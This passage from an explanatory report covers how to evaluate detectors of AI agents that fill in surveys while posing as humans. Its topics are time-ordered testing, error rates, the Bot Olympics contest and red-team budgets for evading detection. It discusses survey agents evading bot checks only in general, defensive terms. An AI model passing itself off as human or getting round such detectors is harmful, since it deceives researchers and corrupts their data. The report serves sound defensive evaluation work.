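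Freezing the detector is awkward for a service that changes every day, as Gmail's filters do, because customers never use the frozen version. A tester can run the same agents against both a frozen copy and the live service. The frozen copy shows how quickly detection declines without updates, and the difference between the two shows how much the updates help. The seller must not know which sessions belong to the test, or its engineers could train on them during the test.

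Testers often need a larger human sample than they might expect. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advises against using its bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because the check may wrongly flag participants. A tester who found no false flags among 30 screen-reader users could rule out only false-flag rates above about 9.5%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 users with no false flags.

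The budget in step 5 should cover hours, money, skill, knowledge of the detector and the number of verdicts the team can see. In the seven-platform survey study, knowledge and practice determined whether every agent was caught or none were. The most useful result would be a series of detection rates, such as those after 10, 50 and 200 hours of work, which buyers could compare with what evasion is worth to their own adversaries.

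### Testing in time order

Malware researchers faced this problem years before AI agents appeared. Android malware changes constantly, yet some published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that many tests of these detectors used training apps that were newer than some of the test apps. They retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware.

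Researchers usually shuffle all the apps, train a detector on nine tenths of them and test it on the rest, then repeat this until every app has been used for testing. A detector can therefore be trained on an app from 2016 and tested on a closely related app from 2014. Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years.

| Detector | F1, apps shuffled | F1, apps in time order |
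|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Part of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, which held one year of apps instead of nine tenths of three years' worth. But when the researchers trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones, the scores were 0.76 and 0.49, which suggests that the order in time also mattered.

They propose three rules for a realistic test:

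- every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test;
- the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period;
- the share of malware in the test must match real use.

Tests of AI-text detectors often break the rule about periods by using older human writing. Jabarian and Imas, for example, used human passages from before 2020 to be sure that no AI model had written them. But a detector tested this way might score higher by telling old writing from new. Recent human writing avoids that problem, but people may have secretly used AI to produce it unless the tester watched them write.

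To summarise how a detector ages, Pendlebury and colleagues define the area under time (AUT). Let f₁ to fₙ be the detector's results in n tests at equal intervals. AUT is the average height of the line that joins them:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

A detector that stays perfect scores 1. Suppose that a frozen detector catches 0.98 of agents at launch, then 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 in tests at six-month intervals:

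AUT = (0.915 + 0.775 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.78

This AUT is an average over 18 months, and by the end the detector catches only 60% of agents. A detector that caught 78% throughout would have the same AUT and would now be much more useful. Testers should therefore also publish the detection rate at each date. They should include the false positive rate each time, because a seller could keep detection high by lowering the threshold.

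The separate results also help a buyer decide how often to retest. If the detection rate fell steadily between the first two tests, it dropped below 90% after (0.98 − 0.90) / 0.13 × 6 ≈ 3.7 months. Monthly tests would have shown this at four months, but quarterly or half-yearly tests only at six.

Testing in time order can also change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. Over 24 monthly tests with a realistic share of malware, its AUT was 0.32, versus 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a detector based on deep learning. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so a buyer who planned to replace the detector soon might still have preferred DREBIN. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

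Image researchers have started to test the same way. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) criticises the common practice of choosing which generators to leave out of training without regard to their release dates. *AI-GenBench* (2025) orders 36 image generators by release date, so that researchers can train detectors on older ones and test them on newer ones.

Detectors don't always do much worse on newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a detector, FOX, that had an average AUROC of 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. Two rivals were almost level with each other across all 33, at 0.916 and 0.915, but scored 0.888 and 0.856 on the newest 14. A buyer who looked only at the overall average would have missed that difference. However, FOX is newer than all of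 these generators, so its designers could have checked it against them before publishing. A harder test would be to freeze FOX now and run it on generators from 2027.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested existing detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and a similar number of authentic images from the same years. Every detector's detection rate fell steadily, while false positive rates stayed fairly stable. A website that judged its detector by complaints from wrongly flagged users would have missed the decline.

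### Mistakes that inflate results

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that shares several authors with TESSERACT, looks for similar problems across computer security. It describes ten common mistakes and checks for them in 30 papers from leading conferences, all of which had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the detector had learned from information that would not be available in practice. More than half tested only in a laboratory, and more than half did not properly consider an adversary.

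Even careful people can easily make these mistakes. All 49 researchers who had a paper in the review and answered a survey agreed that their own paper might contain at least one.

One of the team's experiments shows how a detector can do well for the wrong reason. The researchers combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, DREBIN caught only 84.6%. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so it had partly learned to recognise the store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. Similarly, in a test that compares agents in a data centre with people at home, a detector could score well by recognising the data centre.

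The list is still current advice, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment. But following it once isn't enough for AI detectors, because test collections also become outdated. *AIGI-26* (2026), which introduces a new collection of AI-generated images, points out that benchmark scores reflect the generators available when researchers assembled the data.

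### The Bot Olympics

CloudResearch has proposed a public competition that would cover several of the six steps. Litman (2026) presented the plan in April in *The “Existential Threat” of AI Agents to Survey Research*. Under the plan, anyone can enter an agent, any company can enter a detector, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) judges the entries. The prizes total $50,000.

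For each attacker, 500 verified people and 500 runs of the attacker's agent complete surveys of various types and lengths. MIT assigns the identification numbers and keeps the key, so neither side knows which respondents are human. It then publishes each detector's detection rate and false positive rate, which count equally. New rounds with more advanced agents are supposed to follow about every three months. In CloudResearch's announcement, Litman explains that catching every bot in May doesn't rule out someone building an undetectable one in June.

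This is a much better design than having a company test its own detector on its own agents, because outsiders build the agents, a separate party scores the results, and the public learns how many people the detectors wrongly flagged. However, each attacker's 500 runs come from one agent with varied prompts, so they are weak evidence about other agents.

Recruiting the human participants from Connect may favour the host, CloudResearch, which owns the panel and uses data from its participants to improve its detector. A rival's detector would have no earlier data from these people. Recruiting some participants elsewhere would make the comparison fairer and the false positive rates more informative.

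By July, the size of the test was unclear. In slides for a conference in New York, CloudResearch replaced the 500 people and 500 agent runs in its diagram with "N = 200", but another slide still had the original numbers. If the new figure means 100 people and 100 runs, a detector that flagged none of the 100 people could still have a false positive rate of up to 3%, compared with up to 0.6% if it flagged none of 500.

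The condition for winning also varies by source. In its announcement, CloudResearch offers the prize to anyone whose agent passes its own detection systems, but according to both sets of slides, the winning agent must stay undetected by every defender.

No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. The April slides listed the first round as happening "now". After two webinars in late May, the company wrote that it expected MIT's results within weeks, but in mid-June the competition's page still read "Coming Soon". The July slides again described the first round as current and gave no figures under the heading "What did we find?" The delay may have an innocent explanation, such as difficulty recruiting teams. But at one round every three months, the second should have started by now, and buyers don't yet have results from the first.

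### What an unclaimed prize would show

CloudResearch compares its $50,000 competition to the $1 million prize that the magician James Randi offered for proof of paranormal powers. Nobody ever won Randi's prize, and the company argues that if nobody wins its own, that would be strong evidence that undetectable AI survey fraud doesn't exist yet.

The comparison is weak because people who believe they have paranormal powers usually want to demonstrate them, while someone with an undetectable survey agent may prefer to keep it secret. At $2 per survey, 500 accounts that each complete 50 surveys would earn $50,000 before costs, as much as the prize. Entering the agent would also give defenders hundreds of recordings of it to train on.

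Security specialists have long distrusted such contests. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, cites FEAL, an encryption method whose designers offered a prize in the 1980s for decoding a message. Nobody won, but researchers later broke the method repeatedly. He also argues that prizes are usually too small. At his "conservative" rate of $125 an hour, a $50,000 prize would pay for 400 hours of work. A team with a one in four chance of winning could justify only 100 hours, and fewer at today's rates.

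An unclaimed prize would also mean little if entrants got no feedback. The published rules don't say whether entrants can see the detectors' verdicts and improve their agents before the final test. If they can't, the competition will mainly measure how well detectors catch agents whose builders had to guess how to evade them.

The rules for winning could also hide a serious failure. An agent that always got past CloudResearch's detector would win nothing if another company's detector caught it. It is also unclear how often a winning agent may be caught. If a single detection disqualifies it, an agent that evades detection 99% of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% chance of going undetected in all 500 runs. Such an agent would do serious harm to survey companies, but the prize would probably remain unclaimed. MIT's full results would show such a failure, so they matter much more than whether anyone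 wins.

Some contests provide useful evidence. Schneier makes an exception for the company RSA's challenges to factor large numbers, because researchers were already interested in the problem. Survey agents also interest academics, several of whom have built their own, so the Bot Olympics could attract serious entrants. An unclaimed prize would be fairly strong evidence if MIT also reported that, say, 20 experienced teams had each spent hundreds of hours and seen thousands of verdicts. A successful entry would be easier to interpret, because it would show that evasion was possible on that date and roughly what it cost.

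An independent judge helps in either case. *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* (Schneier, 2001) describes a $10,000 contest to remove copy protection from music files. Researchers claimed to have broken four of the six technologies, but the industry group that ran the contest accepted only two.

### Secrecy and outside checking

CloudResearch and Prolific keep the details of their detectors secret. Robinson argues that describing the methods in detail would be "a gift to the people building the bots". Prolific says its bot check combines more than 20 tests, but does not disclose all of them or their thresholds.

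Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Arp and colleagues recommend testing detectors under the same assumption where possible. But a detector has no key that its owner can easily replace. If a company reveals that it relies on a particular browser property, agent developers can change that property within days, and the company may need months to find another signal.

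Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from everyone except the people who exploit them. Schneier lists several encryption methods that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked, although some had been in wide use for years. Adversaries may not need a published description, since they can learn by trial and error.

Prolific advertises a double refund for any AI agent that its study checks "miss", but the detailed terms cover only submissions that its bot check flags. A researcher who finds a missed agent by other means receives nothing under the guarantee and can't examine the check to find out why it failed.

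Much of the information missing from sellers' reports would be of little use to an adversary. Knowing that a company tested 40 agents and 2,000 people, or that it wrongly flagged six of the people, doesn't help anyone disguise an agent. Sellers have good reason to keep individual signals and exact thresholds secret, but little reason to withhold sample sizes and error rates.

Face recognition offers a model for testing secret systems. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated software that detects attempts to fool a camera, for example with a mask. According to a vendor's press release on GuruFocus, NIST tested 82 algorithms on about 20,000 attacks in nine categories and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST withheld some details of the attacks, which made it harder for developers to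 prepare for only those attacks.

The US Department of Homeland Security published a similar evaluation without naming the vendors. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one vendor then identified itself and said its product had caught every attack while meeting a 3% limit on wrongly rejected people. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, but only those that did well have a reason to reveal themselves, so buyers still can't tell which products to avoid.

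A similar arrangement could work for AI agents. An independent laboratory would keep a frozen copy of the detector and give its attacking team full details under a confidentiality agreement. This would meet the recommendation to test against an adversary who knows how the system works, without revealing those details to real adversaries. The laboratory would publish the error rates, the agents tested and the team's budget, and the company could reveal individual signals once it no longer relied on them. Somebody would have to pay the laboratory, so it should commit before testing begins to publishing the results.

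### Rewriting a claim of "100% detection"

Suppose that an invented company has gone through the six steps and wants to advertise "100% detection of AI agents". Its detector caught all 40 agents in the main test, 12 of which came out after the company froze it. With the same assumptions as in the calculation for Prolific's five agents, the 95% lower bounds on the share of agents it catches are:

- all 40 agents: 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 93%
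- the 12 newer agents: 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

An outside team then built an agent that the detector caught in only 31 of 50 new sessions. The company should leave out precision, which depends on each customer's base rate. An honest version of the advertisement, with 95% ranges in brackets, might read:

> In November 2026, an independent laboratory tested version 4.2 of our detector, which we had not changed since 1 June. It caught all 40 agents in the test, in ten sessions each. None came from a family we had used in training. If these agents are typical, the detector catches at least 93% of agents in use, and at least 78% of those released since June. It wrongly flagged 6 of 2,000 people from three survey panels, or 0.3% (0.1% to 0.7%). Among the 150 who used assistive technology, it wrongly flagged 3, or 2% (0.4% to 5.7%). Three outside specialists, given full knowledge of the detector, 200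 hours, $5,000 and 1,000 practice verdicts, built an agent that the detector caught only 62% of the time (47% to 75%). We will repeat the test with new agents by 28 February 2027. We do not vouch for these figures after that date.
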